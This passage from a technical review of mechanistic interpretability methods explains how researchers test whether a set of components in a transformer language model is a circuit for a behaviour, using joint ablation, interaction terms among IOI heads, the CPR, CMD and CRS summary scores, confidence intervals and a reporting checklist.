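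On that benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran JuntaLearner once per task without tuning. It again did better on kill and net, while Matryoshka Attribution recovered the behaviour with slightly smaller circuits and kept its lead on the official score. Most of that lead came from circuits whose logit difference exceeded the intact model's. On a measure that penalises any departure from the intact model, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution 1.0, out of a maximum of 12 across the 12 combinations of model and task.

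## Testing a whole circuit by joint removal

After a search produces a set of components, the researcher has to check whether that set is a circuit for the behaviour. The usual checks change many components in the same run, so they measure joint effects, even when the researcher chose the components by their individual effects. Any interaction that the individual scores don't capture can therefore affect the result.

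### What the tests compare

Let C be the circuit, O all the components outside it, and Y(all) the output measure when both C and O are at their corrupted values. The table defines five properties researchers test.

| Property | Question | Measurement | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Can the circuit produce the behaviour by itself? | Y(∅) − Y(O) | 0 |
| Necessity | Does the network lose the behaviour without the circuit? | Y(∅) − Y(C) | Y(∅) − Y(all) |
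| Completeness | Does the isolated circuit react to damage as the whole network does? | [Y(∅) − Y(K)] − [Y(O) − Y(O ∪ K)] | 0 for every set K of circuit members |
| Minimality | Does member i contribute anything? | Y(O ∪ K) − Y(O ∪ K ∪ {i}) | Clearly not 0 for at least one set K of other members |
| Specificity | Does removing the circuit spare other tasks? | Y(∅) − Y(C) on those tasks | 0 |

Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness, completeness and minimality as criteria for checking their IOI circuit. A complete circuit contains every component the model uses for the task, and a minimal one contains no irrelevant components. Their circuit did better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests.

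Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues point out that a circuit's faithfulness is the joint effect of noising everything outside it. Faithfulness therefore depends on how the outside components interact, even though the researcher had set them aside as unimportant.

Completeness tests for interaction. The expression in the table equals −I(K, O), the negative of the interaction between K and the outside components. If outside components back up K, the whole network loses less than the isolated circuit does when K is removed, and the expression is negative.

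Gong and colleagues measured this for IOI with the three name movers as K, taking the absolute value of the average. A version of the circuit without the backup heads scored 0.47, and Wang and colleagues' documented circuit scored 0.30. Adding eight heads chosen by conditional co-ablation to the version without backups lowered its score to 0.24. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed gave the best score, 0.18.

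However, that last set does not behave like the documented backups. When Gong and colleagues removed it along with the name movers, the logit difference was 1.71 away from its value when they removed the documented backups and the name movers. The distance was 0.99 for the conditional co-ablation set and 1.24 for random heads. Many different sets can produce the same response to one removal, so a low incompleteness score for a single K is weak evidence that the circuit has the right members, and a full test would have to check every K.

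Minimality and completeness can conflict when components back each other up. Suppose a circuit contains A and B, each a backup for the other. Removing A from the isolated circuit changes nothing, so A looks irrelevant, but without A the circuit would not reproduce the network's response to B's removal. The minimality test in the table therefore allows other members, K, to be removed first, because removing A has its full effect when K includes B.

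### The 26 IOI heads and the other 118

In the first IOI results, patching the 26 circuit heads did more damage than patching all 144 heads. To explain this, we also need the effect of patching the other 118 heads, which Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured on the same prompts.

| Heads patched | Fall in logit difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 | ±0.14 |
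| The other 118 heads | 1.44 | ±0.08 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 | ±0.15 |

The interaction between the two groups is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, which is −2.52 when computed from the unrounded values. It is separate from the −0.91 found earlier, which comes from interactions among the 26 circuit heads.

With the circuit intact, patching the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is also patched, patching them raises it by 1.08. So the same heads help the right answer when the circuit is working and push towards the wrong name when it is not. Patching every head did less damage than patching the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few extreme prompts can't explain this. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues note that Shi and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern when removing edges instead of heads.

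Papers often convert these measurements into shares of the total effect:

- faithfulness = [Y(O) − Y(all)] / [Y(∅) − Y(all)]
- necessity = [Y(∅) − Y(C)] / [Y(∅) − Y(all)]

A perfect circuit scores 100% on both faithfulness and necessity. For the IOI circuit, faithfulness is (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68 = 61%, while necessity is 4.75 / 3.68 = 129%. Neither figure is the share of the behaviour that the circuit explains. The other 118 heads have a necessity of 39%, so the two groups' necessities add up to 168%. The faithfulness of those 118 heads is −29%, so keeping only them is worse than keeping no heads.

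Subtracting the two formulas shows where the gap comes from:

necessity − faithfulness = −I(C, O) / [Y(∅) − Y(all)].

For IOI this is 2.52 / 3.68, or 68 percentage points. The two scores agree only if the circuit and the rest of the network have no net interaction.

These percentages also depend on what counts as the circuit. Wang and colleagues defined theirs as heads at particular token positions, which make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues patched each head at every position, so they removed more than that circuit contains and left less outside it.

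### Supporting a behaviour and being needed for it

Two-component networks show how far faithfulness and necessity can diverge.

| The output … | Circuit | Faithfulness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs either A or B | A | 1 | 0 |
| needs both A and B | A | 0 | 1 |
| gets half from each | A | ½ | ½ |
| any of these | A and B | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components passes both tests in every network. When the components back each other up, a circuit with just one of them can support the behaviour but isn't needed for it, and when they form a chain, it is needed but can't support the behaviour by itself.

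A search for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore tend to leave out backups, since one route is enough to produce the behaviour. The smallest set whose removal disables the behaviour has to include every backup, but only one link from each chain. These sets differ, so someone who wants to switch off a behaviour can't rely on a circuit that has passed only a faithfulness test.

Removal can also disable a behaviour by breaking something that many tasks rely on. In GPT-2 small, patching the first MLP alone destroys performance on IOI and on every other task that Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared with IOI. This MLP would do very well on the necessity test for an IOI circuit, but we would learn almost nothing from that about how the model chooses between Mary and John.

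Their net score guards against this. In full, it is

net = min(1, necessity on the target task) − the average of max(0, necessity on each other task).

Suppose that removing a circuit gives a necessity of 129% on its own task and 40%, 20%, 0% and −20% on four others. The 129% counts as 100%, so extra damage doesn't raise the score, and the −20% counts as 0%, so an improvement on one task can't offset damage to another. The four other tasks then average 15%, and the net score is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

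EAP-IG with signed scores, a gradient method, shows why this matters. In Qwen3-1.7B it matched the strongest methods on necessity for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative for three of the five. It often gave top scores to the same heads on different tasks. On average, 28% of the heads on either of two tasks' top lists were on both, compared with 12% when Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues ranked heads by exact individual effects.

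However, some circuits for different tasks do share components. GPT-2 small uses induction heads for IOI, and induction is one of the comparison tasks, so an accurate IOI circuit can score lower because it includes those heads. A net score also depends on which comparison tasks the researcher chooses. Gong and colleagues avoid this choice by measuring how much a removal changes the model's predictions on unrelated text, but this could miss severe damage to a skill that the text rarely requires.

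### How ablation methods and prompts change the verdict

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly insignificant changes to the ablation method could greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. They concluded that the score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation helps define the task the circuit has to perform.

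Later that year, Li and Janson showed how this can change the assessment of a well-known circuit. They compared the hand-mapped circuits for IOI and Greater-Than with circuits they had optimised for each replacement value, and scored each circuit by how much its predictions differed from the full model's.

| Replacement for everything outside the circuit | Reduction in loss, IOI | Reduction in loss, Greater-Than |
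|---|---|---|
| Optimal constants | 29% | 42% |
| Mean, random prompt or matched prompt | 84–85% | 70–84% |

The first row compares circuits of equal size, and the second compares the hand-mapped circuits with smaller ones. With optimal constants, the hand-mapped IOI circuit looks fairly close to the best possible. With the other replacements, a smaller circuit removes most of the hand-mapped circuit's loss. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation because the hand-mapped circuits arguably contain the important components, but whether they do is one of the things a circuit test is supposed to establish.

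Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it has unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Those hard-coded into a model matched the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The hard-coded circuits show that a real circuit can pass, but they may be easy cases. Most of the compiled Tracr networks discussed earlier, for example, have almost no interaction between a component and the rest of the network.

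One response to the sensitivity that Miller and colleagues reported is to fix the test conditions. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) do this in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) by supplying one counterfactual prompt for each example, so that all methods are tested on the same task. They point out that replacing a name in an IOI sentence with a random one changes the task to choosing the right name over a random name. Fixing the prompt makes scores comparable between methods, but it doesn't show whether a circuit would do equally well with a different counterfactual prompt.

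*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this by finding IOI circuits in GPT-2 using one type of prompt and evaluating them on others. The table shows the faithfulness of some of these circuits, each containing 5% of the model's edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Tested on two-person prompts | Tested on three-person prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.07 | −0.62 |
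| Two people, with filler | 0.33 | −0.18 |
| Three people | −0.03 | −0.85 |

The circuit from the filler prompts does better on ordinary two-person prompts than the circuit found on the two-person prompts themselves. The order of the names also matters. A circuit found on sentences like "Mary and John … John" scores −0.12 on those sentences but 0.20 on sentences that name John first.

The results show that a small change in wording can flip the sign of a single faithfulness score. They don't show that a good circuit would fail to transfer, because these circuits come from attribution patching and perform poorly even on their own prompts.

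### Summarising circuits of different sizes

A method that ranks components produces a circuit of every size, and its faithfulness usually changes with size. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's edges, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways:

- the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better;
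- the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

CPR and CMD exist because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. CPR suits a search for components that help the model do the task, while CMD suits an attempt to explain everything the model does on the task, including what harms its performance.

A circuit that leaves out harmful components can produce a larger logit difference than the full model. This overshoot raises CPR but makes CMD worse.

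A method that finds harmful components does not always get a better CMD score, though. Suppose three components each add 2 to the logit difference and a fourth subtracts 3, for a total of 3. A method that ranks components by the absolute size of their effects puts the harmful one first, while a method that ranks them by signed effect puts it last.

| Components kept | Faithfulness, ranked by size | Faithfulness, ranked by signed effect |
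|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average (as in CPR) | 0 | 1.25 |
| Average distance from 1 (as in CMD) | 1 | 0.42 |

Ranking by size correctly identifies the most influential component but gets the worse score on both measures. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises this objection to CMD and reports its CMD results only in an appendix. The problem arises when a circuit includes a harmful component before enough of the helpful ones, and it disappears once the circuit contains all four.

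#### When the summary reverses the ranking

CPR and CMD also give small circuits very little weight. Both use a linear scale for size, so with MIB's ten sizes, the measurements at 20%, 50% and 100% of the network determine about 85% of the area. The six measurements at 5% or less determine only about 7%, although researchers usually want a small circuit.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues therefore proposed the circuit recognition score (CRS), which averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale:

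CRS = Σ wⱼ · min(1, h(ℓⱼ)) / Σ wⱼ

where h(ℓⱼ) is the score at size ℓⱼ and wⱼ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on that scale. On MIB's ten sizes, circuits with 5% of the network or less now receive about 61% of the weight. The cap at 1 means that overshoot brings neither credit nor a penalty.

Two curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B illustrate the difference. Circuits built from one ranking recover some of the behaviour from the smallest size onwards, while those built from the other recover none until they contain about 1% of the components, and later overshoot.

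| Summary (higher is better) | Early recovery | Late recovery with overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

CPR and CMD both favour the late curve, though CMD only barely. CPR equals 1 minus the shortfall area plus the overshoot area, while CMD is the sum of the two areas. Solving for the late curve gives a shortfall of about 0.02 and an overshoot of about 0.03. Finding nothing at the smallest sizes adds little to its shortfall, because those sizes occupy only a hundredth of the linear scale. Giving more weight to small circuits therefore reverses the ranking, while penalising overshoot alone does not.

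CRS also has limitations. A circuit whose logit difference is five times the full model's gets the same score as one that matches the model exactly. The score also depends on the smallest circuit size tested. Adding measurements at 0.01% of the network would barely affect CPR or CMD, but could noticeably lower the CRS of any method that needs more components than that.

Mueller and colleagues say they cannot anticipate the best or worst CPR and CMD for a realistic network. They trained one model to implement a known IOI circuit, so for that model they could instead measure how well each method ranked the true edges above the others.

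The two summaries sometimes agree. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that a combination of several methods had both the best CPR and the best CMD on the leaderboard for the benchmark's 2025 shared task. But papers often emphasise just one of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for its tests on Llama 3.1, whereas Matryoshka Attribution leads the benchmark in CPR. Readers can't tell from those two results which method finds better circuits, even though both come from the same benchmark.

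## Matching the effect to the question and reporting it

CPR and CMD can rank the same methods differently because they measure different things. For the same reason, a single head may have a small individual effect in the intact network, have a large denoising effect, and contribute decisively to the effect of a joint removal, and all three measurements can be correct. A researcher who picks the effect after seeing the numbers can make many heads look important, so researchers should choose the effect before they start measuring.

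### Seven decisions before the first run

1. Write the question in words, including what someone would do with the answer. "Which heads should we remove to stop this behaviour?" and "Which heads normally produce it?" need different experiments.
2. Name the set of components, and say whether the claim concerns each member or the set as a whole.
3. Decide which other components may recompute. If all of them may, the result is what would happen if someone really removed the set. Holding some fixed shows what the set does when those components cannot respond.
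4. Choose the direction, which means either corrupted values in a clean run or clean values in a corrupted run.
5. Choose the replacement values.
6. Choose the prompts, including the corrupted partner of each one.
7. Choose the output measure, and say whether a positive effect is a fall or a rise.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, defines the effect of a set of components as the average drop in the output measure when those components are set to reference values and the rest of the network is recomputed. This definition settles the third decision and the sign convention, but the researcher must still choose the set, the reference values, the measure and the prompts. A denoising effect, or an effect measured with some components held fixed, needs a different definition.

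The replacement value alone can change the result substantially. In his five IOI instances, Khemais compared patching a circuit with values from another prompt and setting the same circuit to zero. The two effects differed by at least 0.224 on every instance and by 0.852 on one. He treats this as a difference between the two operations, not an error in either.

Writing the decisions down also prevents a search for a favourable result. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether a language model's explanation of its answer reuses the computation that produced the answer. He used separate test items to build each method, to fix choices such as the layer, and to run a single final analysis. He did not use the intervention's success to choose a layer. The equivalent in a circuit study is to choose the heads using one set of prompts and measure their joint effect using another.

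### Which effect answers which question

| Question | Effect | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Does the intact network rely on this component? | Individual noising effect | Clean prompt, one component corrupted |
| How much can this component restore by itself? | Individual denoising effect | Corrupted prompt, one component clean |
| Would removing these components disable the behaviour? | Joint noising effect of the set | Clean prompt, the whole set corrupted |
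| Can these components produce the behaviour by themselves? | Joint noising effect of everything else, ideally zero | Clean prompt, everything outside the set corrupted |
| What takes over when this component is missing? | Conditional effects of the other components, compared with their individual effects | Clean prompt, each candidate corrupted with and without the component |
| By which route does the effect travel? | Path-specific effect | Path patching, which sends different values to different recipients |
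| How should we divide the credit for a joint effect? | An average over contexts, such as the Shapley value | Clean prompt, each component corrupted alongside many different sets of the others |

The *reward-lens* documentation has a shorter table of this kind. It recommends noising to find which components must be intact, denoising to find which components flip the model's preference on their own, and zero ablation when no matched pair of inputs exists. Noising components one at a time would still miss components that back each other up.

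### Three components worked in full

Suppose three heads in one layer, A, B and C, carry everything that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. The logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Eight runs cover every possible subset of the three heads.

| Heads corrupted | Logit difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | – |
| A | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
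| A and B | 1 | 3 |
| A and C | 1 | 3 |
| B and C | 1 | 3 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 4 |

Noising A, B and C individually has effects of 0.5, 0 and 3, so the intact network relies heavily on C, slightly on A and not at all on B.

The denoising effects need no more runs in this case. Heads in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs, and nothing else differs between the prompts, so restoring A in the corrupted run is the same as corrupting B and C in the clean run. That gives a logit difference of 1, up from 0 in the corrupted run. By the same argument, restoring B or C alone also gives 1. Restoring C alone therefore has the same effect as restoring B alone, even though removing C lowers the logit difference by 3 and removing B doesn't change it.

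The interactions are:

- A and B: 3 − 0.5 − 0 = 2.5
- A and C: 3 − 0.5 − 3 = −0.5
- B and C: 3 − 0 − 3 = 0
- all three: 4 − (0.5 + 0 + 3) − (2.5 − 0.5 + 0) = −1.5

B's conditional effect after A's removal is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so B makes up for most of A's loss. This equals the interaction only because B's individual effect is zero. A's conditional effect after B's removal is 3, while the interaction is still 2.5. The two heads are in the same layer, so removing A cannot change B's output. That same output must therefore have a larger effect on the later layers once A is removed, which resembles the case of the two rocks that hit the bottle together.

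For the Shapley value, we average the damage from removing B over the sets of other components already removed. The damage is 0 with nothing else removed (weight ⅓), 2.5 after A (weight ⅙), 0 after C (weight ⅙) and 1 after both (weight ⅓). The weighted average is 0.75, although removing B does not do that much damage in any of the eight runs. The values for A and C are 1 and 2.25, and the three add up to 4.

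| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Reliance on one head | A 0.5, B 0, C 3 |
| What one head can restore | 1 each |
| Disabling the behaviour | Removing C costs 3, removing any pair also costs 3, and removing all three costs 4 |
| Sufficiency of a set | A and C keep the full 4, B and C keep 3.5, A and B keep 1 |
| What takes over for A | B, whose effect rises from 0 to 2.5 |
| Division of credit | A 1, B 0.75, C 2.25 |
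| Route | These runs cannot show it |

The smallest set of heads that keeps the whole behaviour is A and C, but removing those two still leaves a logit difference of 1, which comes from B. A search for heads to remove would also leave a difference of 1 if it stopped as soon as the next head had no effect. It would remove C and then stop, because also removing just A or just B would not reduce the logit difference further.

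Measuring more interactions doesn't always improve a prediction of the joint effect. The individual effects add up to 3.5, close to the joint effect of 4, but adding the three pairwise interactions gives 5.5, which is further away. The individual sum is close only because large interactions with opposite signs nearly cancel.

### Whether to remove interactions from the scores

Many researchers would like a score for a component that doesn't depend on the rest of the network. If a head's effect depends on the state of other heads, it may not carry over to new prompts, or to a model in which someone has edited another part. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues accept that a truly modular description of a component has to explain and control for its interactions. They add that only a full combinatorial or recursive search is certain to do this, and no one can run such a search exactly on a large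 model.

They prefer to report interactions as findings. The interaction between a component and the prompt could show how much the component's role depends on the input, and the interaction between two circuits with no shared components could show whether their functions overlap.

The three-head case supports them, because B has no interaction-free effect that a better method could uncover. Its effect is 0, 2.5, 0 or 1, depending on which other heads are corrupted. Noising measures the effect with both other heads clean, and denoising measures it with both corrupted. Switching to denoising therefore removes INT from the formula only by measuring B in a different context. The Shapley value is a weighted average over all the contexts. Using closer prompts shrinks INT but can also hide part of the mechanism, as happened with the induction heads when the IOI prompts only swapped the two names.

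We can also treat A and B as one component. Its individual effect is 3, which includes the interaction between them. But this no longer measures what each head does, and the combined component still interacts with C, by 4 − 3 − 3 = −2.

It is therefore better by default to report the individual effects and the interactions separately, because readers can add them up but can't recover them from a combined score. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues caution that the IOI circuit has unusually distinct groups of heads, so interactions may be harder to interpret elsewhere. When a function is spread over many components, an interaction between two of them mixes many contributions. It still shows that the individual effects won't predict the joint effect, but it may not point to a particular mechanism.

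### When individual effects are enough

Individual effects are enough when the question concerns one change to an otherwise intact network. Using them for a set of changes requires checking whether they sum to the joint effect. This check is needed even when the prompts are close, because adding the individual effects of two heads on the same path counts the shared part twice, even if noising and denoising agree perfectly.

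Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, turns the check into a procedure. He writes the measurements as

ỹ = Ax + w

where each row of A lists the components that one run changes, x contains their separate effects, and w is whatever the sum misses. The researcher then works from cheap measurements to expensive ones:

1. Estimate x, for example by attribution patching.
2. Change some sets of components by the amount intended in practice, and fit a simple correction such as one scale factor for all the estimates.
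3. Predict the effects of new sets.
4. Add interaction terms only if the error on new sets stays above the noise and the extra terms reduce it repeatedly.

In one of Erramilli's tests, a scale factor raised the share of variance that attribution patching explained on new sets from 0.818 to 0.960.

His two studies of pretrained language models gave different results. For refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, corrected individual effects explained 98.3% of the variance on new interventions, and adding pairwise terms did not detectably improve the predictions. The IOI task in GPT-2 small required an interaction term. He tested terms for three pairs of head groups, and the one for the name movers and negative name movers improved the predictions most, which fits the large interaction between the name movers and L10H7. This is a single-author preprint, and two cases cannot show which outcome is more common.

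The check should use the sets that the researcher intends to remove or keep, because results on random sets may not apply to them. A random set of ten heads from GPT-2 small contains any given pair only 0.4% of the time, so individual effects can predict the joint effects of random sets very well while completely missing the interaction between a pair of backups. Gong and colleagues found that the eleven name movers and backups interact strongly, while a random set of the same size is roughly additive.

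### Stating the estimand and its assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 ask the whole field to say more precisely what its experiments measure. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want each paper to state three things:

- the estimand;
- the intervention class, meaning the manipulations that the claim covers;
- the equivalence class, meaning the explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart.

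They sort evidence and claims by Pearl's three levels of causal question. An association is a pattern in observed data, an intervention shows what a change does, and a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case. Their main example for patching is a study in which researchers change a set of components, observe a change in behaviour, and call the set "the mechanism". The experiment shows that the change is enough to alter the output, but changing other sets might do the same. In the three-head case, the pair A and C keeps 100% of the behaviour, while the pair B and C keeps 87.5%. A researcher with a threshold of 85% could publish either pair as "the circuit".

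In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims with the methods behind them. They judged that 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). In a typical case, a paper described patching results with words such as "performs" or "the circuit".

The figure is uncertain because a language model made the first classification, under human supervision, and seven models that then repeated the task with fixed instructions produced figures from 34% to 66%. Treating "the circuit" and similar conventions as harmless lowers the original figure to 47%. The pilot also scored "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the accompanying checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational one. Joshi and colleagues say that the result concerns language and is not evidence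 that the findings are unreliable.

They also treat necessity as a counterfactual claim that ordinary patching does not establish. This seems too strict for one prompt and one stated replacement value, since running the network a second time gives the answer directly. That run does not show whether the answer would change with another replacement value or another choice of components to hold fixed.

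Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, are concerned with the step from a measured effect to a causal explanation. An identification assumption is a condition that has to hold for that step to be valid. They give three for activation patching:

- the chosen components account for all the causal pathways;
- patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits;
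- the output measure captures the property of interest.

A high faithfulness score does not by itself test any of these. Lin and Liu therefore ask authors to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy behind it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, Lin and Liu also ask for a test or possible refutation and an explanation of how the conclusions would change if it failed.

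An audit of ten papers found none with a section devoted to such assumptions. Five papers offered a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three more did so in part. A larger audit also found no such section in any of 30 papers, but this adds little because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. The ten-paper audit did cover main texts, although the sample was hand-picked and coded by one person.

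Stating the estimand can shorten the list of assumptions. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers changes what other heads contribute, so the assumption about parallel circuits fails. An effect defined with the rest of the network free to respond doesn't need that assumption, because it includes the response. The assumption is needed only to claim that the effect equals what the name movers normally contribute.

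Lin and Liu expect the objection that such sections would become boilerplate, and they answer that reviewers should look for real tests and refutations. A list copied from another paper would help nobody, but stating in one sentence which components could respond would settle several of the disputes over the IOI heads.

### Intervals that allow for checking and searching

Once a researcher has fixed the estimand, the remaining problem is statistical. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* treats the estimand as the average of a score between 0 and 1 over stated populations of prompts and interventions. For patching, the score is the recovery

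(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a logit difference, and values outside the range count as 0 or 1.

The simplest interval uses only the fact that the scores lie in this range. With n prompt pairs fixed in advance, its half-width at 95% confidence is √(ln 40 / (2n)), or 0.030 for 2,000 pairs. This interval is not valid if researchers watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing, as they often do. A version that is valid at every stopping point replaces the 5% error rate with 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²) at each sample size n, so that the error rates over all sample sizes add up to 5%. This increases the half-width at 2,000 pairs to 0.070.

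In the paper, Asiaee recommends a method that gives a much narrower interval when scores vary little. For each possible average m, the method places a series of imaginary bets that would be fair if m were correct. The stake starts at 1, and each score Y multiplies it by 1 + λ(Y − m), where λ depends only on earlier scores. If m is correct, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the interval excludes every m for which it does. At 2,000 pairs, the interval's half-width for the IOI circuits is about 0.005.

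The table shows how many pairs each method needed to establish a given average recovery, for IOI circuits of three sizes in GPT-2 small.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | At least 0.90, simple method | At least 0.90, betting | At least 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | More than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | More than 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

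These are joint denoising effects. Restoring three name movers can recover 96% of the behaviour even when removing them has little effect, so a narrow interval around the 96% can't be used to estimate the effect of removing them. Capping the scores at 1 also changes the estimand. If one prompt recovers 0.4 and another 1.6, the mean recovery is 1.0, but capping lowers it to 0.7.

The population of interventions matters just as much. Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits and tested whether the small version matched the original when both received internal values from another image. The same compressed network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A fidelity score is therefore incomplete without the population of interventions used to measure it.

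Intervals also have to account for searching across many components. If a researcher computes a separate 95% interval for each of 144 heads, about seven intervals will miss the true value on average, even if the method is perfectly calibrated. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by 144. This widens the simplest interval, which fixes the number of pairs in advance, by about half, but widens the version that allows stopping at any point by only about 13% with 1,000 pairs. When comparing two circuits, it helps to run both on the same prompts and interventions and compute the interval for the difference, because variation common to both cancels.

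A researcher may want to use more runs on interventions that have already exposed failures. Asiaee's method allows this by weighting each result so that the average still describes the original population. Without the weights, failures would be overrepresented. However, it is doubtful that the method is faster. In a comparison on five random seeds, ordinary random sampling needed the fewest runs at the median, both to show that a poor abstraction was poor and to certify a good one.

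None of these intervals can show that the chosen effect answers the question, as Asiaee acknowledges.

### A control that resembles the claim

An effect can be real and precisely measured but have little to do with the components' supposed role. Eftekharizadeh's study shows how strict a control has to be. He gave each question an extra sentence that presented a wrong option as an expert's conclusion. In three models, this made that option 64 to 68 percentage points more common as an answer. He then looked for a direction in the model's activations that represented the named option, and changed the activations along that direction while the model generated an explanation of its answer.

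In the strongest case, this had a clearly larger effect than a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the sentence named, which a comparison with the random direction alone would not have shown.

For joint ablation, the corresponding control is a set of the same number of components, matched to the circuit's by layer and individual effect. The researcher should also report how far each intervention moved the activations, because a larger change can do more damage regardless of what the components represent. If ablating the circuit has no larger effect than ablating the control set, the claim is not established. The components may still have the claimed role, since another replacement value or output measure might reveal it.

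### What to report

A complete report of a patching experiment includes:

1. the question, and the effect written as a difference between named runs;
2. the components, their token positions, and how many candidates the search considered;
3. which components could recompute, and the values of any held fixed;
4. the direction of the change and the sign convention;
5. the source of the replacement values, including whether several components took theirs from the same prompt;
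6. the clean and corrupted templates, the number of pairs, and which prompts served for choosing and which for testing;
7. the output measure, with raw effects as well as percentages, and any cut-off;
8. for every claim about a set, the joint effect next to the individual effects;
9. the effects of matched control sets, and of the removal on other tasks;
10. the confidence interval, the spread between prompts, the stopping rule and any correction for searching;
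11. the assumptions behind the explanation, and the alternatives that the experiment did not rule out.

The table gives a visible sign of each common mistake, for someone judging a finished study.

| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
| Predicting a joint effect by adding individual effects | The study has no joint run, or the joint run disagrees with the sum |
| Dismissing a component because its individual effect is small | No run removes it together with components that do similar work |
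| Confusing noising with denoising | The text says "indirect effect" without naming the prompt and the inserted value |
| Calling two components synergistic because removing both does more than removing either | The joint effect is no larger than the sum |
| Treating a sufficient circuit as a necessary one | The study removes everything outside the circuit but never the circuit itself |
| Presenting one circuit as the only one | The study never looked for another set that does as well |
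| Reading a combined effect as the effect of one route | Later components were free to respond |
| Damaging the model in general | Unrelated tasks fail too, or a matched set does as much harm |
| Hiding opposite effects in an average | The spread between prompts is much larger than the average |
| Choosing components and testing them on the same prompts | The effect shrinks on new prompts |
| Applying only one of two masks | In pair after pair, the joint effect equals the smaller individual effect |
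| Stopping when the result looks good | The paper gives an ordinary interval but no planned sample size |
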